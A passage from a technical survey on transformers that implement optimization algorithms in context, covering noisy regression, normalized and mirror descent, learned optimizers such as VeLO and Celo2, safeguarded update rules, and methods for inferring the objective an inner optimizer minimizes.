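The networks so far were given noiseless examples. When the outputs contain noise, fitting them exactly makes predictions worse. For noise of known variance σ², the best method is ridge regression, which adds the penalty σ²‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors. Vladymyrov and colleagues gave each training prompt its own noise level and did not reveal it to the network, which had to estimate from the examples how strongly to regularize.

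They found that linear attention networks did well on this task even with diagonal weight matrices. In that form, each layer has only four learned numbers, a, b, c and k, and applies the same update to every token (x, y):

x ← x + a(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)x + b y Σ yᵢxᵢ

y ← y + c(Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x + k y Σ yᵢ²

The terms with a and c make up GD++. The other two let the layer respond to noise.

The k term rescales every output by 1 + kΣyᵢ². Noise raises the sum of squares, so a negative k shrinks the outputs more in noisy prompts. Ridge regression has nearly the same effect. For inputs with equal variances, it multiplies the least-squares solution by about n/(n + σ²), which for n = 20 examples is 0.95 at σ = 1 and 0.69 at σ = 3.

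The b term affects the next gradient step. If rᵢ are the residuals of the least-squares fit and b has a small effect on the inputs, the term multiplies the size of that step by

1 + bΣrᵢ²

With b negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps, and stopping short of the minimum fits less of the noise. The same term adds a multiple of each example's output to its input, and this gives the network somewhere to store a running sum of gradients. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that the layers then follow a rule resembling

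u ← (1 − β)u + ∇L(w),  w ← w − ηu

where u plays the part of the previous step. They call it momentum-like because the real rule has matrices in place of β and η, and an extra gradient term. The algebra holds for any diagonal network, but does not show that a trained one converges faster because of u.

The paper's other theorem shows that two layers can be enough to produce the ridge regression answer if the noise takes one of two known levels and the prompts are infinitely long. The layers do this with a gradient step followed by a rescaling. The theorem does not prove that training finds parameter settings that do this.

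The experiments used 20 examples in 10 dimensions and networks of one to seven layers. GD++ alone did about as well as ridge regression with a single noise level for all prompts. Full networks with two layers did little better, but from three layers on, the error fell across the whole range of noise. With five or more layers, the networks matched or beat a version of ridge regression that estimated the noise in each prompt and was tuned to the noise distribution. An iterative version of the untuned estimator, based on gradient descent, needed about 100 iterations to converge. This comparison shows that the trained rule is efficient. The team did not remove the terms one at a time from a trained network, so the suggested role of each term comes from the theory.

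### A division built into softmax

With softmax attention, the division by the sum of the scores can become part of the update. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* studies classification with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1 and the exponential loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)

which theorists often treat as a form of logistic regression. Its gradient is an average of the vectors −yᵢxᵢ, each multiplied by its exponential. Dividing the gradient by the loss turns those exponentials into positive weights that add up to one, which is what a softmax produces. A single softmax head can therefore perform this normalized step exactly:

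w ← w − α∇L(w)/L(w)

The paper trains such a layer to reproduce one step of plain gradient descent. The layer cannot do so exactly, because it has no way to leave out the division. For Gaussian inputs of variance σ², and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², training provably converges to a normalized step with a step size close to

α exp(σ²/2)

where α is the teacher's step size. The extra factor is approximately the loss at the starting vectors used in training, all of length one. It cancels the division there, so student and teacher nearly agree on the training data.

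Plain and normalized gradient descent behave differently when the layer runs repeatedly. For two one-dimensional examples with yᵢxᵢ equal to 1 and 2, both are on the correct side by a wide margin at w = 3, and the loss is 0.026. The plain gradient has shrunk to 0.027, but the normalized gradient is still 1.05. Plain gradient descent therefore slows down as the fit improves, while the normalized version keeps moving. Over L passes, the normalized version's direction approaches that of the separator with the widest margin, with an error of order log(n)/(αL). The looped network repeats the one trained layer, so the theorem does not cover loops trained end to end.

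### Multiplying probabilities

Softmax also suits problems in which the unknowns are probabilities. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, generated sequences in which each token depends on one of the m tokens before it. The token g places back is chosen with probability p_g, and the new token is then drawn using a table of transition probabilities. The network can store this table in its weights because it is the same for every sequence, but it has to infer the probabilities p_g from the prompt because they change from one sequence to the next.

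Ordinary gradient steps fit this problem badly. Subtracting 0.1 from a probability of 0.05 makes it negative, and nothing keeps the total at one. Mirror descent multiplies instead:

p_g ← p_g exp(η ∂ℓ/∂p_g) / Z

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the sequence and Z makes the results add up to one. Both rules come from the same recipe, which is to improve a linear approximation of the objective while paying a penalty for moving. Gradient descent penalizes squared distance. Mirror descent, in this form, penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio of the new probabilities to the old. Setting the derivative to zero then fixes the logarithm of that ratio, so the update becomes a multiplication.

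D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a network of three attention layers that performs one such step, starting from equal probabilities. For each token, the first layer computes how likely each of the m positions is to have produced it. The second layer averages these values over the sequence, and the third multiplies the averages by a learned number and applies a softmax. With two positions, averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and a multiplier of 5, the estimates become 0.88 and 0.12. The softmax distinguishes this step from one step of expectation–maximization, another standard method for this problem, which would keep 0.7 and 0.3 as the estimates.

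D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that the construction is exact in the limit of very large attention scores, and that one step agrees to first order with the best possible (Bayesian) estimate when the evidence is weak. The evidence that trained networks use the same method is experimental. Three-layer networks, trained from scratch on sequences with five kinds of token, matched the construction in accuracy and had very similar attention patterns. Five-layer networks were about as accurate as two steps of mirror descent, and some were more accurate on long sequences. For these deeper networks they compared only accuracy, so the networks may use a different method.

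### Rules for a limited number of steps

Numerical analysts usually judge a method by how it converges over many steps. Outer training instead minimizes the error at the network's depth, which can favour different rules. For the earlier prompts with two examples per dimension, the best step size for a network with one plain gradient step is 2/3, which leaves 33 percent of the squared error. With two steps, the best sizes are 0.45 and 1.26, which together leave 14 percent in either order. Stopping after the first step would leave 40 percent if the smaller step came first and 86 percent if the larger one did, both worse than the best single step.

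Those two steps give exactly the same prediction as two steps of the best heavy-ball method. An outer loss that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish the two methods, or the two orders of the steps, but Cai and Cao's loss could because it scored every estimate. So whether a network learns momentum or varying step sizes may depend on which intermediate results the loss scores.

The best update rule sometimes stops short of the inner objective's minimum. D'Angelo and Flammarion found that running mirror descent to convergence gave worse predictions than stopping after a few steps, because the probabilities that maximize the likelihood of a single sequence overfit it. In noisy regression, the smaller steps in Vladymyrov and colleagues' networks have a similar effect.

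A rule fitted this closely to its training conditions may be less general than a textbook method. When Vladymyrov and colleagues trained on only two noise levels, networks with full weight matrices had lower error on those levels than networks with diagonal matrices, but higher error on other levels. More steps during training can make the rule more general. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that moves towards a general gradient descent solver as the number of iterations in training grows, and improves on unfamiliar data even though its training loss was already zero. Learned optimizers, which researchers train on purpose, have a related problem when their training runs are short.

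The number of passes used in training also affects how larger looped transformers use each pass, though nobody has shown that their passes are gradient steps. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained models of 46 to 110 million parameters with a learned gate that sets the strength of each pass. When training sometimes used a single pass, the gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5, and later passes made only small corrections to the first. When training always used at least two passes, the gates stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, and the models lost little accuracy when run for up to twice the largest number of passes used in training.

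## What networks trained to be optimizers show

Researchers also train small networks to be optimizers on purpose. These learned optimizers replace hand-written rules, such as gradient descent, for training other networks. Like an inner optimizer, a learned optimizer gets its update rule from training, but researchers choose the loss it has to reduce, supply the gradients and can run it for thousands of steps. Learned optimizers are therefore good for testing methods of analysing unknown optimizers, and they show where trained update rules fail.

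### How a learned optimizer works

At each step, a learned optimizer receives the gradient of the target network's loss, usually with running averages of past gradients and their squares, and outputs a change to every weight. Most designs apply the same small network to each weight separately, so they work for target networks of any size. Many also keep a memory h for each weight x, which changes with the gradient g:

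h ← F(h, g),  x ← x + r·h

Here F is the network and r is a vector that turns the memory into an update, and training sets both. Momentum has the same form. Its memory h is a single number, F(h, g) = βh + g, and r is minus the step size.

Researchers train a learned optimizer by having it train a target network for a fixed number of steps, in what is called an unrolled run, and scoring it by the target network's average or final loss. They then adjust the optimizer's own weights to improve the score and start a new run. This process is called meta-training and corresponds to outer training. Researchers can compute the gradients for the adjustment by backpropagating through the whole run, but these tend to explode or vanish when the run is long. Larger projects instead use evolution strategies, which perturb the optimizer's weights at random and move them towards the perturbations that scored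 better.

### Finding momentum at a fixed point

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained four recurrent networks as optimizers. Each network received only the gradient as input, and its runs lasted 200 steps. One solved random linear regression problems, and another minimized the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable test problem with a curved valley. The other two trained small classifiers, one for points in a plane and one for handwritten digits. Each network had a lower average loss over its runs than momentum, RMSProp and Adam. (RMSProp and Adam are standard methods that scale each step by the size of recent gradients.) The comparison used the best of 2,500 settings for each of these three methods. On regression, the network's advantage came from the early steps, and momentum did better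 late in the run.

The researchers first held the optimizer's memory fixed and plotted its update for a range of gradients. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the step size. Momentum shifts the line up or down, RMSProp changes its slope, and gradient clipping, which caps the effect of large gradients, flattens its ends.

The second tool describes how the memory changes. A fixed point is a memory state h* that F leaves unchanged when the gradient is zero, and the team found such states by numerically minimizing ½‖F(h, 0) − h‖². Near a fixed point, F is approximately linear:

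F(h, g) ≈ h* + J(h − h*) + bg

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the memory, and b is the derivative with respect to the gradient. Along the eigenvectors of J, the memory separates into independent numbers vⱼ, which follow, apart from a constant,

vⱼ ← βⱼvⱼ + αⱼg

This is the momentum rule, and the eigenvalue βⱼ determines how quickly a gradient's influence decays. At βⱼ = 0.9, the influence falls below half after seven steps, and at βⱼ = 0.99 after 69.

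The Jacobian has as many eigenvalues as the memory has dimensions, but on the first three tasks only one or two of them mattered for the update. In the clearest case, a regression optimizer with less training than the final one had a single dominant eigenvalue. The momentum coefficient and step size that Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated from it matched the best values for those problems, which can be derived by hand. Running that component alone reproduced the behaviour of the whole network almost exactly. The digit optimizer was more complicated, with a line of fixed points instead of a single one and momentum spread over several timescales.

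### Clipping, schedules and adaptation

The update plots also levelled off for large gradients, which is a soft form of clipping. On regression, nearly all gradients fell in the straight part of the curve. On the Rosenbrock function, where the curvature changes greatly outside the valley, more gradients reached the flat part.

To look for a schedule, the researchers fed the optimizers only zero gradients. The memory drifted to its fixed point along directions that r ignores, so the weights did not change, but the slope of the update curve did. On regression and digits, the slope rose and then fell, like the warm-up and decay that practitioners often set by hand. These optimizers received no step count, so they used the drift in their memory to track time.

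To study adaptation, the team held the gradient at various nonzero values and found the fixed point for each. Larger gradients led to fixed points with flatter update curves. Several large gradients in a row therefore pull the memory into a region where steps are smaller. This resembles the effect of RMSProp, but the step size depends on where the memory settles rather than on division by a running average.

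The researchers acknowledge that these findings are a list of mechanisms, not a complete algorithm. They suggested fitting a formula to the whole update rule, and *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) does this. It records a trained optimizer's inputs and outputs as it runs, then searches for a short expression that reproduces the relationship between them. Unlike the derivation of the EAGLE rule, which simplified weights, this method needs only the recorded inputs and outputs.

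### Applying the analysis to transformer layers

Nobody appears to have used fixed points and eigenvalues to identify an optimizer in a transformer's layers, so this use remains a proposal. The token vectors would take the place of the memory, and each layer the place of F. If a layer takes a gradient step, the relevant eigenvalues should be the error factors 1 − ηλ, one for each curvature λ of the prompt's loss. For heavy-ball momentum with step size α, each curvature gives two eigenvalues z, the solutions of

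z² − (1 + β − αλ)z + β = 0

The two methods would have quite different eigenvalues. For large prompts with two Gaussian examples per dimension, gradient descent with its best fixed step size of 2/3 has real eigenvalues between −0.94 and 0.94, while heavy-ball with α = 1 and β = 1/2 has complex pairs, all of magnitude √β ≈ 0.71. A perfectly preconditioned step has eigenvalues of zero. Researchers can compute λ from the inputs, so they could check these predictions for each prompt.

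The method would need changes to work on a transformer. A learned optimizer receives its gradient as an input, so its Jacobian describes only the optimizer and the eigenvalue is β itself. But a transformer layer computes the gradient internally, so its eigenvalues depend on both the update rule and the curvature of the prompt, and a momentum coefficient of 0.5 shows up as 0.71.

Depth is another difficulty. The memory has time to settle near a fixed point over two hundred steps, but twelve layers may be too few. Layers with separate weights also have separate Jacobians, possibly with different eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues of one layer do not determine the combined effect of several. Looped transformers avoid this second problem by repeating the same layer. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) linearizes such a network around the fixed point of its repeated layer. It proves that if every eigenvalue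 has a real part below 1, suitable damping stops the network from oscillating without moving the fixed point. For example, a gradient step with ηλ = 2.4 overshoots. Its eigenvalue is −1.4, so the error alternates in sign and grows. Scaling the step by 0.75 changes the eigenvalue to −0.8, and the error shrinks. Von Oswald and colleagues used the same factor to stabilize their repeated layer.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes the Jacobian of every layer in several language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, treating each layer as one step of a dynamical system. About 98 percent of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians come in complex pairs, but so would about 99 percent of the eigenvalues of a random Gaussian matrix of the same size, so the pairs are not evidence of momentum. Eigenvalues would be informative only if they tracked the curvature of a known problem,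 and such a problem is easiest to set up with regression prompts.

### Generalization to larger models and longer runs

VeLO took more compute to train than any other learned optimizer. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022) meta-trained it on a wide range of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network takes in summary statistics, the loss and the fraction of the run completed, and generates the weights of a tiny network that updates the individual entries. Without tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

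VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those in its meta-training. It fell behind tuned baselines on models above roughly 500 million parameters, and few of its meta-training tasks had reached even 5 percent of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. Its performance also depended on run length, which had been at most 200,000 steps in meta-training. On one task, predicting the energies of crystals, it was far better than a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 steps its results got worse even in absolute terms. It also did poorly when a finished run was extended. In 620 tests, letting the step count run past the planned total was the worst option 52 percent of the time. An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), found that VeLO was sensitive to the number of steps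 specified in advance and was not consistently better or faster than standard optimizers.

Later work used far less compute. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that Celo (2025) needed only 24 GPU-hours, but learned a step-size schedule along with the update rule and failed on large tasks. Their new optimizer, Celo2, learns only the update rule, and the user sets the step size and schedule. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involved classifying 8 × 8-pixel images, with runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 still trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It also worked for 50,000 steps on an image task, 25 times the length of its longest meta-training run.

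Two changes to meta-training account for much of this. First, Celo2 divides each update by its root-mean-square size, so the network learns only the pattern of the update and the user's step size controls the scale. Second, Moudgil and colleagues randomly rescaled the weights of the target networks, which exposed the optimizer to gradients of many sizes. They measured both effects with a simplified version of Celo2 on a language model of 30 million parameters:

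| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Both changes | 3.812 |
| No normalization | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No random rescaling | 4.417 |

Normalization helped only when it was also present during meta-training.

Some of Celo2's success comes from parts that people designed. It orthogonalizes its matrix updates with the Newton–Schulz iteration, as the hand-designed optimizer Muon does, and leaves one-dimensional parameters to AdamW. In one comparison on a 124-million-parameter language model, Celo2 and Muon differed only in the update they orthogonalized. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 and 3.3564, so the learned part hardly affected the end result. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) compared optimizers on 12 small tasks without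 tuning for each task. Celo2 averaged 6 percent worse than Adam with default settings, while VeLO averaged 4 percent better.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, traced the weakness on long runs to starting every meta-training run from random weights. The optimizer is then trained repeatedly on early steps and less on later ones, which are harder because earlier errors have accumulated. Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and starts most later runs from there. This alone made meta-training unstable, so ELO first trains the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon, then gradually shifts to training it to reduce the loss directly.

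The gain was largest for a simple learned optimizer without Celo2's orthogonalization. When it was used to train an image transformer on ImageNet, a large image collection, the transformer's accuracy rose from 32 to 75 percent, compared with 74 percent for AdamW. With Celo2, accuracy rose from 75.9 to 76.4 percent. In language modelling, Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon at 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still best at 1.3 billion.

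### Lessons for inner optimizers

Meta-training scores an optimizer only on what happens within its training runs, just as outer training scores a transformer at a fixed depth. Metz and colleagues scored VeLO on the final loss, and the loss under VeLO sometimes stalled or rose before falling sharply near the end of a run. With inner optimizers, the loss can likewise rise at some layers.

An optimizer can still work beyond the number of steps it was trained on. The looped networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained did so, even on inputs with a different covariance. The optimizer that Choi and colleagues built was trained on only 160 steps, yet after 250,000 updates it beat Adam on one small language model and nearly matched it on another. VeLO, by contrast, uses the amount of training left as an input. A plausible explanation is that an update rule extends to longer runs more easily when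 it doesn't depend on its position in the run. An ordinary transformer's rule does depend on position in a sense, because each layer has its own step size. If this explanation is right, repeating an ordinary transformer's layers should be less reliable than running a looped network for longer.

The results on normalization are also relevant to inner optimizers. Doubling all the inputs in a regression prompt multiplies the curvature by four, so a stored step size that was safe, like those in the networks that learned EAGLE, can then cause divergence. A layer that scaled its step by the size of the current prompt's data would avoid this. Varied training tasks may also help, but inner optimizers may not handle shifted data the way learned optimizers do.

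### Guarantees from a safe step

Safeguarding makes a trained update rule reliable by checking its proposals and falling back on a trusted method when they fail. A common check is the Armijo condition. For a step of length a in direction d, it requires

f(x + ad) ≤ f(x) + c a ∇f(x)·d

where c is a small positive number. The loss has to fall by at least a fraction c of what the slope at x predicts. If it does not, the method shortens the step and tries again. In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026), the network's correction affects only the first step length that the fallback procedure tries. The method never accepts this proposal unchecked in the part that the convergence proof covers, so a bad prediction costs time but not convergence. An optional emergency branch can take steps without the check, and the proof excludes it.

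Such guarantees often concern only the long run. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) describes a safeguarding scheme by Heaton and colleagues whose iterates provably converge eventually. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) points out that eventual convergence does not bound the error after a limited number of steps. Its method trains a sequence of step sizes and momentum values with a loss that includes a term for the worst-case error after a fixed number of iterations. Such a bound is more relevant to a transformer because its depth is fixed.

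Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, avoid rejecting steps altogether. They start from a trusted method π that multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ < 1 at every step, and add a learned term v:

xₜ₊₁ = π(xₜ) + vₜ

The network may choose any vₜ whose size shrinks at least as fast as γᵗ times a polynomial in t. The combined method provably still converges at the rate γ, up to a polynomial factor. Conversely, under mild conditions, every method that converges at this rate has this form for some choice of v. The restriction on v therefore doesn't rule out any method that converges at this rate, whereas a safeguard may reject steps that would have helped.

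The polynomial factor matters when there are few steps. Suppose π halves an error of 1 at each step, and the learned term always adds (1/2)ᵗ in the wrong direction. After t steps the error is (1 + 2t)/2ᵗ. At ten steps, that is 2.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for π alone, even though the guarantee holds.

All of these methods need access to the current estimate and to the loss or its gradient. An ordinary transformer exposes neither, so researchers would have to locate the estimate in its activations or build a layer with a known solver into the network. The guarantees also cover only whether the optimizer reaches the minimum of a given loss. Designers supply that loss for a learned optimizer, but researchers first have to find out what loss an inner optimizer minimizes.

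## Identifying the objective being minimized

To find out what loss an inner optimizer minimizes, researchers usually guess a loss, work out what each layer would contain if the network were reducing it, and look for those quantities in the activations. This test can refute the guess but cannot fully confirm it, because different losses can lead to the same activations, and some update rules reduce a loss without following the gradient of any function.

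### Positing a loss and probing for it

For transformers trained to predict dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues posited the squared error of Φ, the matrix that predicts each observation from the one before, plus a penalty of (1/2λ)‖Φ‖² on large entries. Let S be the matrix whose columns are the earlier observations. The model that minimizes this loss then predicts

(Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ)(SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ

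A network can work through this formula from right to left. Its layers would first compute (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹sₜ, the current observation multiplied by the inverse Hessian, and a single gradient step would then give the prediction. If a network does this, both the preconditioned observation and the next observation should be easier to read from the activations of deeper layers. The two probes described earlier confirmed this for both linear attention networks and standard softmax transformers, and they became more accurate as the sequence grew.

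The probe for the next observation is the weaker test, because any network that predicts that observation well must make it readable. The probe for the preconditioned observation is more specific, since a method such as nearest-neighbour lookup doesn't need that quantity. But if the earlier observations cover all directions about evenly, SSᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, and the preconditioned observation is nearly a rescaled copy of the raw one. A linear probe could then read it from a network that does no preconditioning. Longer sequences often cover the directions more evenly, so the improvement with depth is better evidence than the improvement with length.

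The posited loss also has to specify the inputs. An explicit seven-step optimizer accurately described seven-layer softmax transformers on partly observed and nonlinear systems when it received suitable features. These features were several past observations joined together for the partly observed systems, and the system's true nonlinear features for the nonlinear ones.

Von Oswald and colleagues then built an attention layer that solves the posited problem exactly. If standard transformers approximate this solution over many layers, a network with the new layer should do better with fewer layers. A two-layer network, with one softmax layer followed by the new layer, outperformed every other model they tested. The result is consistent with the posited loss. But for fully observed linear systems, least squares also gives the maximum-likelihood answer, so every accurate network has to come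 close to it, whatever its layers compute.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers trained on linear regression with several textbook predictors instead of assuming a single loss. The closest match was gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Large networks approached the Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all weight vectors, weighted by their probability given the examples.

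In this setting, two of the descriptions give the same output on every prompt. If the noise has variance σ² and the true weights come from a Gaussian with variance τ², the Bayesian prediction, which averages over possible weights, is exactly that of ridge regression, which minimizes a loss with the penalty (σ²/τ²)‖w‖². Evidence that distinguishes the two could therefore come only from the activations. Akyürek and colleagues found preliminary evidence that late layers encode the weight vector nonlinearly, but a probe flexible enough to read a nonlinear code may do part of the calculation itself.

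### Different losses, same steps

Suppose each layer of a network halves the error in two perpendicular directions. Gradient descent on either of two losses would do this:

| Loss | Curvatures | Step sizes | Error left by each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | half in both directions |
| Second | 1 and 4 | 0.5 and 0.125 | half in both directions |

The preconditioner in the second row makes the step smaller where the curvature is higher. Only the product of step size and curvature affects the error, so the layer's behaviour on this prompt doesn't show which of the two rows describes it.

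Both losses have the same minimum, but they rank imperfect answers differently. For example, suppose answer A has an error of 2 in the first direction and answer B has an error of 1.5 in the second. The first loss is 2 for A and 1.125 for B, so it favours B. The second loss is 2 for A and 4.5 for B, so it favours A. This matters for a shallow network, which may never reach the minimum. After three layers, an eighth of the error remains in each direction, and the network outputs one of the imperfect answers that the losses rank differently.

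The close match between trained single-layer networks and one gradient step from zero identifies the step, but it does not show that the objective is the squared error. At w = 0, the gradient of the squared error is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The linear function −(1/N) Σ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) has this gradient at every w, and it has no minimum. One step from zero is therefore the same for both functions.

A second layer makes it possible to distinguish the squared error from the linear function. Under the squared error, the second step depends on the residuals left by the first, whereas under the linear function it repeats the first step. Starting from nonzero weights also distinguishes them, because residuals then enter the first step. The single-layer sequence models that matched a step from learned starting weights are therefore better evidence for the squared error than those that start from zero.

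### Updates that follow no gradient

Before trying to identify the loss that produces an update, one can test whether any loss could produce it. If an update equals −∇f for some smooth function f, its matrix of derivatives is minus the Hessian of f, which is symmetric. Changing w₂ must then affect the update of w₁ exactly as much as changing w₁ affects the update of w₂. Conversely, if the matrix is symmetric at every point, the update is the gradient of some function.

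The update −Aw fails the test if, in the block notation used earlier,

A = (1 1; −1 1)

The update with components −w₁ − w₂ and w₁ − w₂ is not the negative gradient of any objective. Raising w₂ by 1 lowers the first component by 1, while raising w₁ by 1 raises the second by 1. For a gradient, these two changes would be equal. On any circle around the origin, the update points partly inward and partly counterclockwise. If it were the negative gradient of an objective, that objective would decrease at every step of a counterclockwise trip around the circle, yet it would have to return to its starting value.

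The update nevertheless shrinks w. A step of size η multiplies ‖w‖² by (1 − η)² + η², which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1, so w spirals in to the origin. The loss ½‖w‖² falls at every step, though the steps do not follow its gradient. With small enough steps, the same update also lowers ½(w₁² + 4w₂²). A falling loss is therefore not enough to show that the steps follow its gradient.

Preconditioned gradient descent can also fail the test, because the derivative matrix of −M∇L is −MH, which is symmetric only if M and H commute. Checking for real eigenvalues is a finer test, because MH always has them when M is fixed, symmetric and positive definite (so −M∇L never points uphill). The eigenvalues of A are 1 ± i, so the update −Aw cannot come from any loss with such a preconditioner. Momentum can also give complex eigenvalues, so researchers would have to rule it out before concluding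 that an inner procedure has no objective.

This restriction disappears if the preconditioner may change from point to point. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that any update that lowers a loss in small steps equals a positive definite matrix times the negative gradient of that loss. They mention in-context learning as one case, with layers in the role of time. Write g for the update and y for the negative gradient. The update points downhill if y·g is positive, and then the matrix

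M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + α(I − ggᵀ/(g·g))

turns g into y for any positive α, because the first term maps g to y and the second maps it to zero. The inverse of M is the required preconditioner. (Here M multiplies the update, whereas in the earlier sections M multiplied the gradient.) For −Aw with the loss ½‖w‖² and α = 1, the preconditioner is (1 −1; −1 3) at the point (1, 0) and (3 1; 1 1) at (0, 1). It turns as w moves around the origin.

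If a step of any size lowers a convex loss such as the squared error, it can be written as preconditioned gradient descent, because the loss must decrease from the start of the step. Calling a layer "preconditioned gradient descent on L" therefore adds nothing to the observation that it lowers L, unless the preconditioner must satisfy some further condition. The stored matrices that Ahn and colleagues analysed satisfy such a condition, because each stays the same for every prompt.

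Shoji and colleagues also calculated the least extreme matrix that works. If ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient, the smallest possible condition number of M is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

It equals 1 when the two directions agree, 5.8 when they are 45 degrees apart, and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. They suggest its reciprocal as a measure of similarity. Researchers could use this measure to compare candidate losses and prefer those that need only a mild correction.

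### Temporal-difference learning

Some trained transformers do implement an update that is not gradient descent. The examples come from policy evaluation, a problem in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states by a fixed rule and collects rewards, and the task is to estimate each state's value, the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps further on multiplied by γᵏ. If φ describes the current state and φ′ the next one, the estimated values are w·φ and w·φ′. After a reward R, temporal-difference (TD) learning makes the update

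w ← w + α(R + γw·φ′ − w·φ)φ

The bracket is the difference between the current estimate and a target, R + γw·φ′, that also depends on w. TD learning ignores this dependence when differentiating, so it is called a semi-gradient method. Differentiating the target too replaces the final φ with φ − γφ′, which gives the residual gradient method.

The asymmetry appears when three states follow one another in a cycle and each has its own weight. The update for state 1 depends on w₂ because state 2 comes next, but the update for state 2 depends on w₃ and not on w₁. TD learning therefore fails the symmetry test. Two of the three eigenvalues are also complex, so no fixed preconditioner turns it into gradient descent. Small steps along the average update still bring w closer to the true values, just as the spiral above approaches the origin.

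Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that linear attention can perform the temporal difference (TD) update. Each token holds φ, γφ′ and R. Each layer replaces the reward with the current TD error for the next layer to use, just as a regression layer replaces the target with a residual. They also constructed weights that implement the residual gradient method, so the architecture allows both methods.

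They then trained a linear attention network that applies one layer three times, with every weight trainable. The tasks were 4,000 random variants of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment, with four features per state. The learned weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the construction for TD learning, up to scale, and not the one for residual gradient. TD learning also emerged in networks with separate layers and in networks with softmax attention. It did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task.

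The name "TD learning" is less informative for single-layer networks. When w = 0, the terms that involve w vanish, and one TD step becomes the sum of each reward times its φ, which is also the first step of least-squares regression on the immediate reward. The single-layer networks that Wang and colleagues trained learned weights that ignore the next state. The next state affects the answer only in deeper networks, so only those networks are evidence that training found TD learning.

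The outer training in these experiments also used TD learning, so the network may have merely copied its training algorithm. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training some networks on Monte Carlo returns instead. These returns are the discounted rewards actually collected after each state, and training on them directly reduces the squared error of the value estimates. The networks applied one linear attention layer 30 times and were trained on 20,000 tasks with γ = 0.9. Over 20 runs, both kinds of outer training produced the same TD weights.

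The training prompts listed every state once, along with its average successor. With these prompts and the TD weights, each pass through the layer accounts for one more future reward. After L passes, the estimate is off by at most γᴸ times the largest value, or about 4 percent of that value for 30 passes. The expected outer update at these weights provably shrinks to zero as L grows, for both kinds of training.

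The Monte Carlo networks clearly show that outer training on an ordinary squared error can produce an inner procedure that does not follow the gradient of any function. One can still define a loss that the procedure lowers, such as the distance to the true values, but computing such a loss requires already knowing those values.

### Inferring an objective from choices

Operations researchers have long studied a similar problem, called inverse optimization. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes it as the reverse of finding a decision from a given objective and constraints. It starts from decisions and finds an objective or constraints that would make them optimal, or nearly so. Many objectives usually fit the observed decision perfectly.

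An objective that is zero everywhere belongs to every such set, because it makes all decisions equally good. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, discuss this for someone who picks the option x with the highest score c·x from a set of options X. They measure how badly a guess ĉ explains the choice by

max ĉ·x′ − ĉ·x

where the maximum runs over all options x′ in X. The guess ĉ = 0 always gets a perfect score of zero. A common remedy is to exclude it, for example by requiring that the entries of ĉ are non-negative and add up to one. A second measure avoids the problem by asking how much the chooser would lose, by their true objective, if they followed the guess's recommendation.

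Varying the options narrows the set. Someone who prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1) must have c₁ at least as large as c₂. If the same person prefers (0, 3) to (1, 0), c₁ is at most 3c₂. If c₁ and c₂ add up to one, c₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Sakaue and colleagues show that a suitable learning method brings the average of both measures down to zero at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of choices. If the best option always beats the others by a clear margin, even the total stays bounded as T grows.

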